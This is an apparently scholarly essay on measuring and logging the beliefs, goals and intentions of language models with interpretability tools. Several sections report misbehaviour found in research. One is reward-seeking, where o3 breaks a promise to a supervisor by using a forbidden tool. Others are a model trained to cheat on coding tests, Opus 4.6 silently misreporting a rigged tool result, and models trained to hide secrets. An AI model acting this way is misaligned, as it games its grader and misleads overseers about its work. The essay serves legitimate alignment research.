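Suppose an agent takes an umbrella if *pG* > (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is its credence in rain, *G* is what it gains from having the umbrella if it rains, and *C* is the nuisance of carrying it if it doesn't. One agent thinks rain is unlikely but hates getting wet, with *p* = 0.2, *G* = 8 and *C* = 1, so the two sides are 1.6 and 0.8. Another thinks rain is as likely as not but minds getting wet less, with *p* = 0.5, *G* = 2 and *C* = 1, so the two sides are 1 and 0.5. The left side is twice the right for both agents, so both take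 the umbrella. Measuring the strength of their preference by making the umbrella more of a nuisance to carry doesn't distinguish them either, because both become indifferent when *C* reaches 2. A researcher couldn't tell from these choices whether to log a credence of 0.2 or 0.5.

A researcher can tell the agents apart by changing what they believe. Suppose both hear a forecast they trust and adopt a credence of 0.5. The second agent behaves as before, but the first now has 4 on the left and 0.5 on the right, and will carry the umbrella until *C* reaches 8. This works only if the researcher knows that the forecast changed the credence to 0.5 and did not change the dislike of rain.

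Another approach is to offer the agent a choice between a prize if it rains and the same prize if a spinner with a known chance *q* lands on red. It should prefer the rain bet as long as *p* is greater than *q*, however much it likes the prize, so the first agent switches to the spinner bet when *q* reaches 0.2 and the second when it reaches 0.5. This assumes that the prize is worth the same in either weather. If the prize is taxi money that is worth twice as much in the rain, the rain bet is worth 2*p* and the spinner bet *q*(1 + *p*). The first agent then switches at *q* = 1/3, and the researcher logs its credence as 1/3 instead of 0.2.

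### What representation theorems assume

Representation theorems generalize this reasoning. They show that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, there are credences and utilities for which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

Frank Ramsey sketched the first in "Truth and Probability" (1926). He starts with a proposition *N* that the agent doesn't care about in itself, such as that a coin landed heads. Suppose the agent prefers outcome *A* to outcome *B*, but is indifferent between "*A* if *N*, *B* otherwise" and "*B* if *N*, *A* otherwise". Its credence in *N* must then be 0.5. Ramsey uses *N* to build gambles that show when two differences in utility are equal, and this gives a scale of utility. Once the scale exists, he can measure any other credence. If the agent is indifferent between *B* for certain and a gamble that gives *A* if it rains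 and *C* otherwise, then

$$p=\frac{u(B)-u(C)}{u(A)-u(C)}$$

If *A* has a utility of 10, *B* 2 and *C* 0, the credence in rain is 0.2. The method works only if we can find a proposition like *N* and the agent values each outcome the same whichever gamble leads to it.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives credences and utilities from preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) summarizes the result: preferences that satisfy conditions such as transitivity yield a single set of credences, and utilities that are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. One of the conditions is the sure-thing principle, that a choice between two acts should not depend on states in which both have the same outcome. The uniqueness also depends on treating each outcome as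 equally valuable in every state, an assumption that fails for the taxi money.

Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker avoid dividing the world into acts, states and outcomes. In their theory, an agent has preferences among propositions, so it can prefer that it rains to that it stays dry. This suits a thought log, whose entries are about propositions, but it makes credences harder to determine. Measure utility so that the agent's present prospects have a value of 0. For a suitable number *c*, the credences and utilities

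$$P'(X)=P(X)\,\big(1+c\,u(X)\big),\qquad u'(X)=\frac{u(X)}{1+c\,u(X)}$$

produce exactly the same preferences as *P* and *u*. For example, an agent might have a credence of 0.5 that a match will go ahead, with utility 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. Setting *c* = 0.5 turns this into a credence of 0.75 and utilities of 2/3 and −2. No choice among propositions could show which description was right, unless the agent's utilities had neither an upper nor a lower limit.

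All these theorems also assume that the agent has a settled preference between any two options, however strange, and that its preferences stay the same while it answers an enormous number of questions. Even then, they show only that the agent chooses *as if* it had the credences and utilities. Keeling and Street distinguish a behaviorist view, in which credences are just numbers that summarize choices, from a mentalist view, in which they are states that help cause the choices. They argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models usually mean the mentalist kind. A thought log needs to record that kind because it is meant to explain what a system does.

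### Preferences from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utilities to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers into the probability that the model would choose *x* over *y*. They then looked for the average utilities *μ* and variances *σ*² that best fit

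$$P=\Phi(d),\qquad d=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Here *P* is that probability and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time. The variances account for variation in the model's answers.

The fit improved with model size. For the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, both when the question gave the probabilities and when the model had to supply them, such as the probability that a given party wins the next presidential election. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting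 the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

They also trained linear probes to predict the fitted utilities from a model's activations, and in larger models the probes did nearly as well as the fitted utilities. There is no list of the model's true goals to train on, so this method uses the model's choices as labels. But a probe trained this way will reproduce any flaws in those choices.

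The results that attracted most attention concerned exchange rates. For each good *X*, such as lives saved in a certain country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of *N* units:

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

Setting two curves equal shows how many units of one good the model would trade for another. By this method, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States, although it might deny any such preference if asked directly. A slight preference in the model's answers can look like a shocking moral view, because small differences between the curves can produce large exchange rates. If both curves have the same slope *a*, the exchange rate is *e*^(Δ*b*/*a*), where Δ*b* is the difference in *b*. With *a* = 1, a rate of ten requires a difference of 2.3, but with *a* = 0.1, a difference of 0.23 is enough.

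A more basic difficulty is that models' answers can be unstable. Mazeika and colleagues treat the order of the options as a framing effect and average over it, so a model that always picks "A" gets a probability of 0.5 for every pair, just like a model that is indifferent between the options. Averaging is reasonable if the model has a preference and order only adds noise, and they found that larger models answered more consistently across framings. But averaging over order corrects for only one kind of variation, and Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the preferences leading models express vary a great deal with the format of the question.

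Even completely stable answers would not show how the model arrived at them. A model that answered by estimating what most people would prefer could produce a smooth ranking with hardly any cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models get larger, and suggest that shared training data is the cause, which fits this explanation quite well. The choices also have no consequences. The result supports an entry such as "ranks *x* above *y* when asked", but finding out whether the model would act to bring *x* about requires a test in which it can act.

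### Stated, sampled and internal confidence

Researchers usually try to measure credences without measuring desires. Keeling and Street describe three ways of finding a model's credence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is, ask it a hundred times who directed the film and count how often it names Fincher, or give it the statement and read the probability of "True" as the next word.

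Keeling and Street doubt all three. A single stated number is one draw from a range of numbers the model might have given. Counting answers averages out this randomness, but the count depends on settings that the user chooses. One is the temperature *T*, which enters when a program converts the model's raw scores *x* into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

If "yes" scores 1 point more than "no", and there are no other answers, the model answers "yes" 73 percent of the time at temperature *T* = 1, 88 percent at *T* = 0.5 and 62 percent at *T* = 2. Its credence presumably doesn't change with the temperature. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from the full range of answers, but they see no positive reason to think that the frequencies match credences. Using the probability of the word "True" has a further problem,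 because it is the probability of a word and not of a proposition.

If all three methods measured one underlying state, their results should at least agree. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement among ten sampled answers, and a probe trained to predict that agreement from the model's state before it answered. They tested five small Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions. Stated confidence was nearly uncorrelated with the other two measures (0.086), which agreed moderately with each other in most cases. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports weak agreement between stated and internal confidence on individual questions, across 30 models and 10 tasks.

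Stated confidence did not even agree with itself. Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels such as "mostly guessing", and for a decision to answer or pass. The number and the label had a correlation of only 0.126. In the third format, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost 2, and passing scored 0. The expected score for answering is

$$p-2(1-p)=3p-2$$

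so a model that wants points should answer whenever its credence is above two-thirds. The models gave a number of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet they passed in 26.8 percent of those. Perhaps the numbers were not their credences. But they may also have had no desire for points, or failed to work out what the scoring implied. Like the umbrella, the decision to pass reveals a credence only if we already know what the model wants.

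The signals also differed in how well they predicted correct answers. The table gives results for the 842 questions that had all three signals. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers. Resolution measures how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecast.

| Signal | Calibration error (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
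|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error mainly because, after rescaling, it stayed close to the overall accuracy of 28 percent. In the same way, a weather forecaster who gives the average chance of rain every day is well calibrated. In a model trained for forecasting, a probe did better than stated probabilities even on calibration, with an error of 0.044 against 0.093 (*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, 2026).

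The probe may not have found what the model really believes, because predicting whether somebody is right is different from reading their credence. A gambler may be 90 percent sure of every horse he backs and win a third of the time. A friend who knows his record can predict his success much better than he can, but the gambler's credence is still 0.9. A probe trained on correct answers may likewise predict the model's success without reading its credence. Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs on the model's own consistency, which is closer to credence, but on factual questions a simple classifier given only the words of the question often did about as well as the probe's earliest successful readings. Until the measures agree, it would be better to log each number with the method that produced it than to combine them into one credence.

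### Changing beliefs to expose a goal

Work on language models uses an equivalent of the trusted forecast in the umbrella example, relying on the belief-desire-action principle. Changing a model's belief about what would satisfy a desire should change its behavior only if that desire was affecting the behavior.

Højmark and colleagues used this to study reward-seeking, by which they mean how far a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. A model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to help the user behave identically as long as the grader rewards helping the user, so the researchers gave models beliefs that set the two against each other:

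1. They described a fictional world in which the grader prefers one harmless style of code and users prefer the opposite. A language model expanded each preference into about 4,600 documents, such as memos and news articles.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

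The researchers implanted the beliefs through training because a model might disbelieve such odd claims in a prompt, or recognize them as a test. They measured the effect as a difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

Here *R*₁ is how often the model uses the style when the grader prefers it, and *R*₂ is how often it does so when users prefer it. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'.

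Changing only the belief about the grader would not have been enough. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style. It adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership would want to follow the law, so the experiment had changed two beliefs at once. Stating opposite preferences for the two parties prevents this inference.

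To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target on simple Python tasks and on most of the others. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of the four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already did. The method also gave sensible results for a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had independently trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. That model shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

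They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a tool but can't finish the job without it. The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, but 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. Sensitivity to the grader also generally rose during training on coding style, while the gaps between other pairs, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

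This is better evidence of a goal than a ranking of imaginary outcomes, because the goal affects what the model does. The entry is still incomplete, because it doesn't show whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or wants to avoid modification and believes that approval will prevent it. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both, but the two models could behave very differently once nobody was grading them. The result also comes from one training run and from copies that the researchers had altered. Since every measurement requires retraining, the method can establish a standing disposition for a class of tasks but can't follow a goal from moment to moment.

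A running log would need an internal state to track. Højmark and colleagues mention a promising candidate from Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, where steering against a representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward.

### Finding a plan in a circuit

Intentions allow a different approach, because an intention should exist before the action it controls. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) explains that, on Bratman's account, intentions store the results of deliberation for later use. We can therefore look in a language model for a state that represents a later part of the text and helps to produce it.

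One candidate is the function vector, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) describe in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They gave models a few examples of a task, such as finding a word's opposite, and found that a small number of attention components carry a compact representation of the task. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a new prompt, without examples, makes the model perform the task. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, cite the function vector as evidence of a state with a "world-to-mind" direction of fit. An intention has this direction of fit because it is supposed to make the world match it, whereas a belief is supposed to match the world. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, illustrates the difference by contrasting the belief that there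 is beer in the fridge with the intention to put some there.

Lindsey and colleagues, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), found another candidate by using attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They build such a graph for a single prompt:

1. They train a set of cross-layer transcoders to imitate the model's multilayer perceptrons. Like sparse autoencoders, transcoders use a few active features at a time, but they reproduce what a component does to its input instead of copying the input. Friedman and Duede describe the result as a simplified replacement for the original model.
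2. They run the prompt, keep the attention patterns from the original model, and add whatever correction is needed to make the replacement's activations match the original's.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output. With attention fixed, a contribution is the strength of the earlier feature multiplied by the weight of the connection. A feature with strength 3 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1.5.
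4. They work backward from the output, discard weak connections, and group features with similar meanings.

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, since the replacement model may reach the same output in another way. The researchers therefore test important features by changing them in the original model. The graph also doesn't show why attention moved information from one word to another.

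In the study's best-known example, the model completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there led the model to write a different line ending in "habit", and adding features for "green" led it to write a line that built up to "green". The earlier words in the line also changed, so the features affected how the model reached the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

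Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found the same kind of effect in other models, including some with only about 1 billion parameters. Steering at the end of the preceding line changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The ability doesn't seem to require a very capable model, which may be a reason for caution in interpreting it.

### Commitment and Plan B

Williams compares function vectors and the features behind such rhymes with five marks of intention drawn from Bratman. According to Friedman and Duede's account, he finds that these states plausibly have the function of bringing about what they represent, and that they can have abstract content that a model can satisfy in more than one way. They can also concern something at least ten tokens ahead, which is a short time by human standards but suggests that longer plans are possible.

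There is weaker evidence that these states involve commitment or fit into a wider system of plans. In the rhyming case, an alternative that the model doesn't select still influences what it writes. In Friedman and Duede's example, a model selects "hat" but produces a line that would also suit "cat". Williams concludes that if these states are intentions, they are so in a different sense from ours. In the podcast, he suggests that there may be no clear yes-or-no answer to whether they are intentions, and that it could be more informative to say which features of intention a state has.

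Friedman and Duede reply that people keep backup plans. Someone who intends to drive to a wedding may choose a route that passes a train station in case the car breaks down, but she has still decided to drive. A model that keeps "cat" available might be doing something similar.

This shows that a model can be committed to a plan even when an alternative influences it, but not that the model is committed. When researchers suppress "rabbit", the model writes "habit", which we would expect whether "habit" was a fallback or the two words were competing until the end of the line. The two cases should differ when the first plan remains possible but becomes slightly less attractive. The driver doesn't switch to the train because the fare has dropped by a dollar. Researchers could make "habit" a slightly better ending halfway through the line and see whether the model stays with "rabbit". A couplet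 leaves little room for this test, and agents that work on one task for hours would be much better suited to it.

Chalmers's proposal for mechanism logging would be useful here, because a model that planned its rhyme at the line break could write the same couplet as one that found the rhyme only at the last word, and a log inferred from the text would be identical for both. For the entry "intends to end the line with 'rabbit'", a mechanism log could list the features responsible, when they became active, and what happened when they were suppressed. It could also record that "habit" was active, without classifying it as a fallback or a competitor. For the o3 models, a similar log might show whether a representation of being modified contributed to the pursuit of the grader's approval. If it did, that would be evidence that the model wanted approval as a means to something else.

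## Translating activations into sentences

A probe produces a number, a sparse autoencoder produces a list of features, and the J-lens produces single words, so someone still has to turn the result into a log entry. Two newer methods use a language model to write sentences. An activation oracle answers questions about another model's activations, and a natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question. Either can produce a sentence that already looks like a log entry, such as "the user's first language is probably Russian". But language models are good at writing plausible sentences, so the description may depend very little on the activation.

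### Asking questions about an activation

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) builds on LatentQA, a task that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024. In this task, a language model receives activations as part of its input and answers a question about them in ordinary language. Earlier LatentQA models handled narrow tasks, such as describing what a model believed about its user. Karvonen and colleagues wanted an oracle that could answer questions unlike those in its training.

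Their oracle is a copy of the target model, the one under study, with some additional trained weights. Its prompt gives the layer that the activations came from, a placeholder for each activation, and a question. Near the start of the oracle's computation, a program adds the target's activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the placeholder:

$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

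The double bars stand for a vector's length. The program rescales *v* to the length of *h* without changing its direction, so that large activations don't outweigh the oracle's own. For example, if *v* is (30, 40), its length is 50, and if *h* has a length of 2, the program adds (1.2, 1.6).

The oracle learned from about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about hidden instructions. The target might have instructions to talk like a pirate, and the oracle has to describe its tone from the activations.
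- Yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true.
- Predicting up to 20 tokens that come before or after the activations in a text. This accounts for about 600,000 of the examples, because any text can supply them without labels.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that researchers had trained to hide something. The oracles had not been trained on such models. In the first of four tasks, a model gives hints about a secret word but never writes it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. In the second, a model behaves as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. In the third, a model follows an encoded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle scored 59 percent, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier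 method. The oracles outperformed earlier interpretability methods on all three kinds of secret, and outperformed the best prompting-only method on two.

The fourth task used models trained to give bad advice. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the retrained model's and gave the oracle the difference. The oracle matched the existing method, with an average score of 2 out of 5. At that score, an investigator could identify the subject of the training, such as risky financial advice, but could not tell that anything was wrong with the model.

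In another test, the researchers trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle about that person's favorite food, sport and so on. Oracles for three open models were right about 14 percent of the time, up from about 5 percent before oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 percent of the time. The low scores may be partly because the open models had not learned the facts firmly. They correctly answered over 80 percent of direct questions about these people, but did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no.

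### Right answers for the wrong reason

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tests the published oracles for Qwen3 models and describes two ways an oracle can be right without reading the state it is asked about. It can recover the nearby text from the activation and paraphrase it, which is close to what most of its training rewards. If the text mentions modular arithmetic, for example, the oracle can easily guess that "the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic." An oracle can also answer from background knowledge. If someone asks whether a Chinese model is hiding information about Tiananmen Square, the oracle can guess from the question alone that it is.

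On three tasks where paraphrasing could not help, the oracles performed at or near chance. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, they produced the same few numbers whatever the problem was. They could not reliably tell whether a model had changed its answer to please the user when its written reasoning never mentioned the user. They also could not identify what a model was confused about when a puzzle left out key information. In one version of this test, the oracle received activations from identical phrases, such as "That means we only need to", written about complete and incomplete problems. It gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases.

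Other researchers later found that the scoring was part of the problem. The Qwen oracles tended to answer "No" to nearly everything, so their accuracy on one test for sycophancy was 0.50. Ranking the cases by how close the oracle came to answering "Yes" gave an AUROC of 0.83. The researchers also trained improved oracles on text written by the target model, asking how its reasoning would continue and choosing questions whose answers the earlier text would not reveal. The new oracles were much less vague, but only slightly more capable, and they still made things up.

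Asking the same question several times also helps. On the secret-word task, with a better choice of activations, a single answer was right 46.6 percent of the time. In the 19.4 percent of cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, the agreed answer was right 94.3 percent of the time. A log that kept only those cases would have few false entries but many gaps. Checking for agreement also doesn't filter out a bias that affects every answer, such as a tendency to produce the same few numbers for any sum.

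### Rebuilding the activation from the text

An oracle covers only what somebody thinks to ask, and the question itself gives it something to guess from. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid both problems by training two copies of the target model together. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes an explanation *z*. The other, the reconstructor, receives only *z* and tries to produce *h*. It consists of the target's layers up to the one that *h* came from, plus a final step that turns its result into the estimate. Training minimizes the average squared error:

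$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

Here AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's estimate. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from guessing the average activation *h̄* every time:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

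Training has two stages:

1. In the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.
2. In reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes explanations of new activations and earns a higher reward when the reconstructor gets closer to the original. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations at the same time. The finished systems reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

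The reward doesn't require readable text. Some early runs without the warm start drifted into gibberish while their FVE kept rising. The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model together prevent this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points, and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

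Explaining activations without choosing a question in advance proved useful when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 began to answer some English messages in other languages. In one case where it answered in Russian, explanations of its activations described the writer as a Russian speaker well before the message mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. A probe could probably have detected "the user is Russian" too, but nobody would have had a reason to build one.

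Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, so describing every activation at one layer of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. A log of a day of an agent's work would therefore have to sample a small share of its activations, and could miss a judgment that was active only briefly.

### One episode as a log

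Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes this as misrepresenting the tool's result, and the question was whether the model meant to deceive the user.

The researchers had three kinds of evidence: the transcript, an attribution graph, and readouts from a system that described activations in free text. The last was apparently an early natural language autoencoder, although the system card calls it an activation oracle. Chalmers's format has no column for evidence, but with one added, the log might look like this:

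| Order | Attitude or event | Degree | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judgment | not given | The answer is 491 | Readout; the graph supports "ends in 91" |
| 2 | Action | none | I run the tool | Behavior alone |
| 3 | Judgment | not given | The tool's result ends in 92 | Attribution graph |
| 4 | Action | none | I report 491 | Behavior alone |
| 5 | Judgment | not given | My report is misleading | Readout; related features |

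According to the attribution graph, the model had worked out its answer while reading the problem, before it ran the tool. Both 491 and 492 influenced the report, but the earlier answer had the stronger influence. Reason logging would therefore link line 4 to line 1, and this link is the most useful part of the log. It also explains why the log has no entry for a goal of deceiving the user. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no references to deception until the model had given the wrong report. They concluded that the model had noticed a discrepancy rather than planned one. But a short description can leave things out, so the lack of earlier references is weaker evidence than the graph.

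Line 5 required the most interpretation. One readout described the assistant as "attempting to provide a subtly wrong answer", but 491 is the right answer to the problem and is wrong only as a report of what the tool returned, so copying the readout literally would contradict line 1. Changing the readout's "the assistant" to "I" also assumes that the model applied the description to itself. The model might instead have been classifying the transcript as one in which an assistant misleads a user, as it could for another model's transcript.

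Anthropic found some other support for line 5. Features related to deception and mistakes became active after the model gave its answer. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hmm, are you sure?". Users sometimes react this way to correct answers too, so it would help to know how often the model writes such replies after an honest report. The evidence is good enough to log that the model registered a problem with the report, but not that it "believes that it has lied".

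The empty "degree" column is also a limitation. The readouts give no credence for 491, and the graph shows only that one influence was stronger than another in this computation. The log would look the same whether the model was almost certain of 491 or barely preferred it to 492.

### Editing the explanation

The reconstructor turns text into activations, so researchers can also use it to test a readout. They change a few words, reconstruct both versions, and add the difference between the results to the model's activation:

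$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert},\qquad \Delta=\mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}})-\mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$$

The number *α* sets the strength of the change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet about the carrot, this time with Opus 4.6. The explanation at the end of the first line repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The model then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd or incomplete.

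This shows that the reconstructor can produce a direction that affects the rhyme. It is less clear whether this supports the original explanation, because adding a "mouse" direction might make the model write "mouse" whether or not it had been planning to write "rabbit".

Another experiment addresses part of this worry. The model was told to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the explanations to say that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded, without adding anything about odd numbers. After this edit, the model gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when they added a random vector. This is much closer to changing a belief and seeing the effect on action. However, the model's original behavior depended on small details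 of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

A test on math problems suggests that a random vector is too weak a comparison. Gemma 3 27B had to find the smallest *n* for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, which gives 65 and 63, but Gemma answered 561. The explanation of its activation mentioned Carmichael numbers, a type of composite number, and 561 is the smallest of them. This seemed to reveal the mistake, and editing the explanation to describe powers of two corrected the answer.

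The researchers tried similar edits on 65 problems. A problem's own edit corrected the answer in 11 cases, and an edit from another problem, chosen at random, corrected it in 10. Gemma also mentioned Carmichael numbers in 3 of 10 attempts when it had to invent an explanation from the problem and the wrong answer, without access to the activation. The edits on these problems are therefore very weak evidence about what the original explanations got right. For the reward experiment, it would help to know whether an edited explanation from an unrelated prompt also leads the model to choose odd numbers.

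### Invented details

The explanation of the carrot couplet also contained the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses it to illustrate confabulation, a specific and confident statement that nothing in the system supports. Anyone can catch this invention by checking the prompt, but an invented statement about what the model was planning could be just as confident, and there would be no text to check it against.

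Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the errors they could check. They ran the Opus 4.6 system on ordinary text and had another model split each explanation into claims and compare these with the text. About 64 percent of claims about the theme were true, compared with 28 percent about named people or things and 24 percent about finer details. False claims were usually related to the topic. For example, for a passage about Korean historical records, the system named a real historical source that the passage didn't mention.

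Claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the explanations of nearby tokens. Removing a true claim also tended to worsen the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this effect was too unreliable to determine whether a particular claim was true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes and repeated claims when they read the explanations. This is sensible, but repetition is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. The same verbalizer writes every explanation, and neighboring activations have much in common, so it could easily repeat a mistake.

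The preference for themes is a problem for a log, because an entry's value often lies in its details. The entry "The text concerns deception" might be reliable, but a reader also needs to know who is deceiving whom and whether the model intends the deception. The autoencoder gets this sort of detail wrong most often in cases where its output can be checked.

More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Their rate stayed roughly flat for the Claude models, and *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved on three open models. The explanations still became more useful to a separate model that made predictions from them, so they were gaining both information and false statements. A modified training method, Flow-NLA, kept most of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth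 of confabulation.

### What a good reconstruction shows

Other researchers tested how much the truth of the explanations depends on the warm start. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, an older and much smaller model than Opus 4.6. In one run, every description Claude wrote for the warm start ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within 100 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

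In a second run, they told Claude to describe each text falsely. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. Reinforcement learning did much less to correct these descriptions:

| Warm start | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE at the end | Claims true of the text at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
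| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The second system reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, but nearly all its claims were false. The ordinary system's share of true claims also fell during reinforcement learning, from 21 percent to 7.6 percent. That is far below the share for the Opus 4.6 system, so the result may not carry over to larger models. But the Opus 4.6 system had the lower FVE, about 0.61, so a higher FVE does not reliably indicate more truthful explanations.

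A false description can work because the reconstructor learns what the verbalizer's mistakes mean. If the verbalizer writes "Portuguese fishing villages" whenever the text is about Latin American crafts, the reconstructor can learn to produce an activation for Latin American crafts. More generally, let *π* be any reversible way of replacing one explanation with another. If the verbalizer writes *π*(*z*) instead of *z*, and the reconstructor undoes the change first, then

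$$\mathrm{AR}'(\pi(z))=\mathrm{AR}(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z)))=\mathrm{AR}(z)$$

and the loss is exactly the same. The training objective alone therefore gives no reason to prefer a true description to a systematically false one. That preference has to come from the warm start, from the penalty for drifting away from it, and from what the two models already know about language. The paraphrasing tests make an arbitrary code less likely, but a false sentence can survive paraphrase and translation perfectly well.

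*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the same distinction between identifying an activation and describing it. The phrase "the woman in the red coat" may lead you to the right person at a party even if her coat is orange. Similarly, an explanation can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

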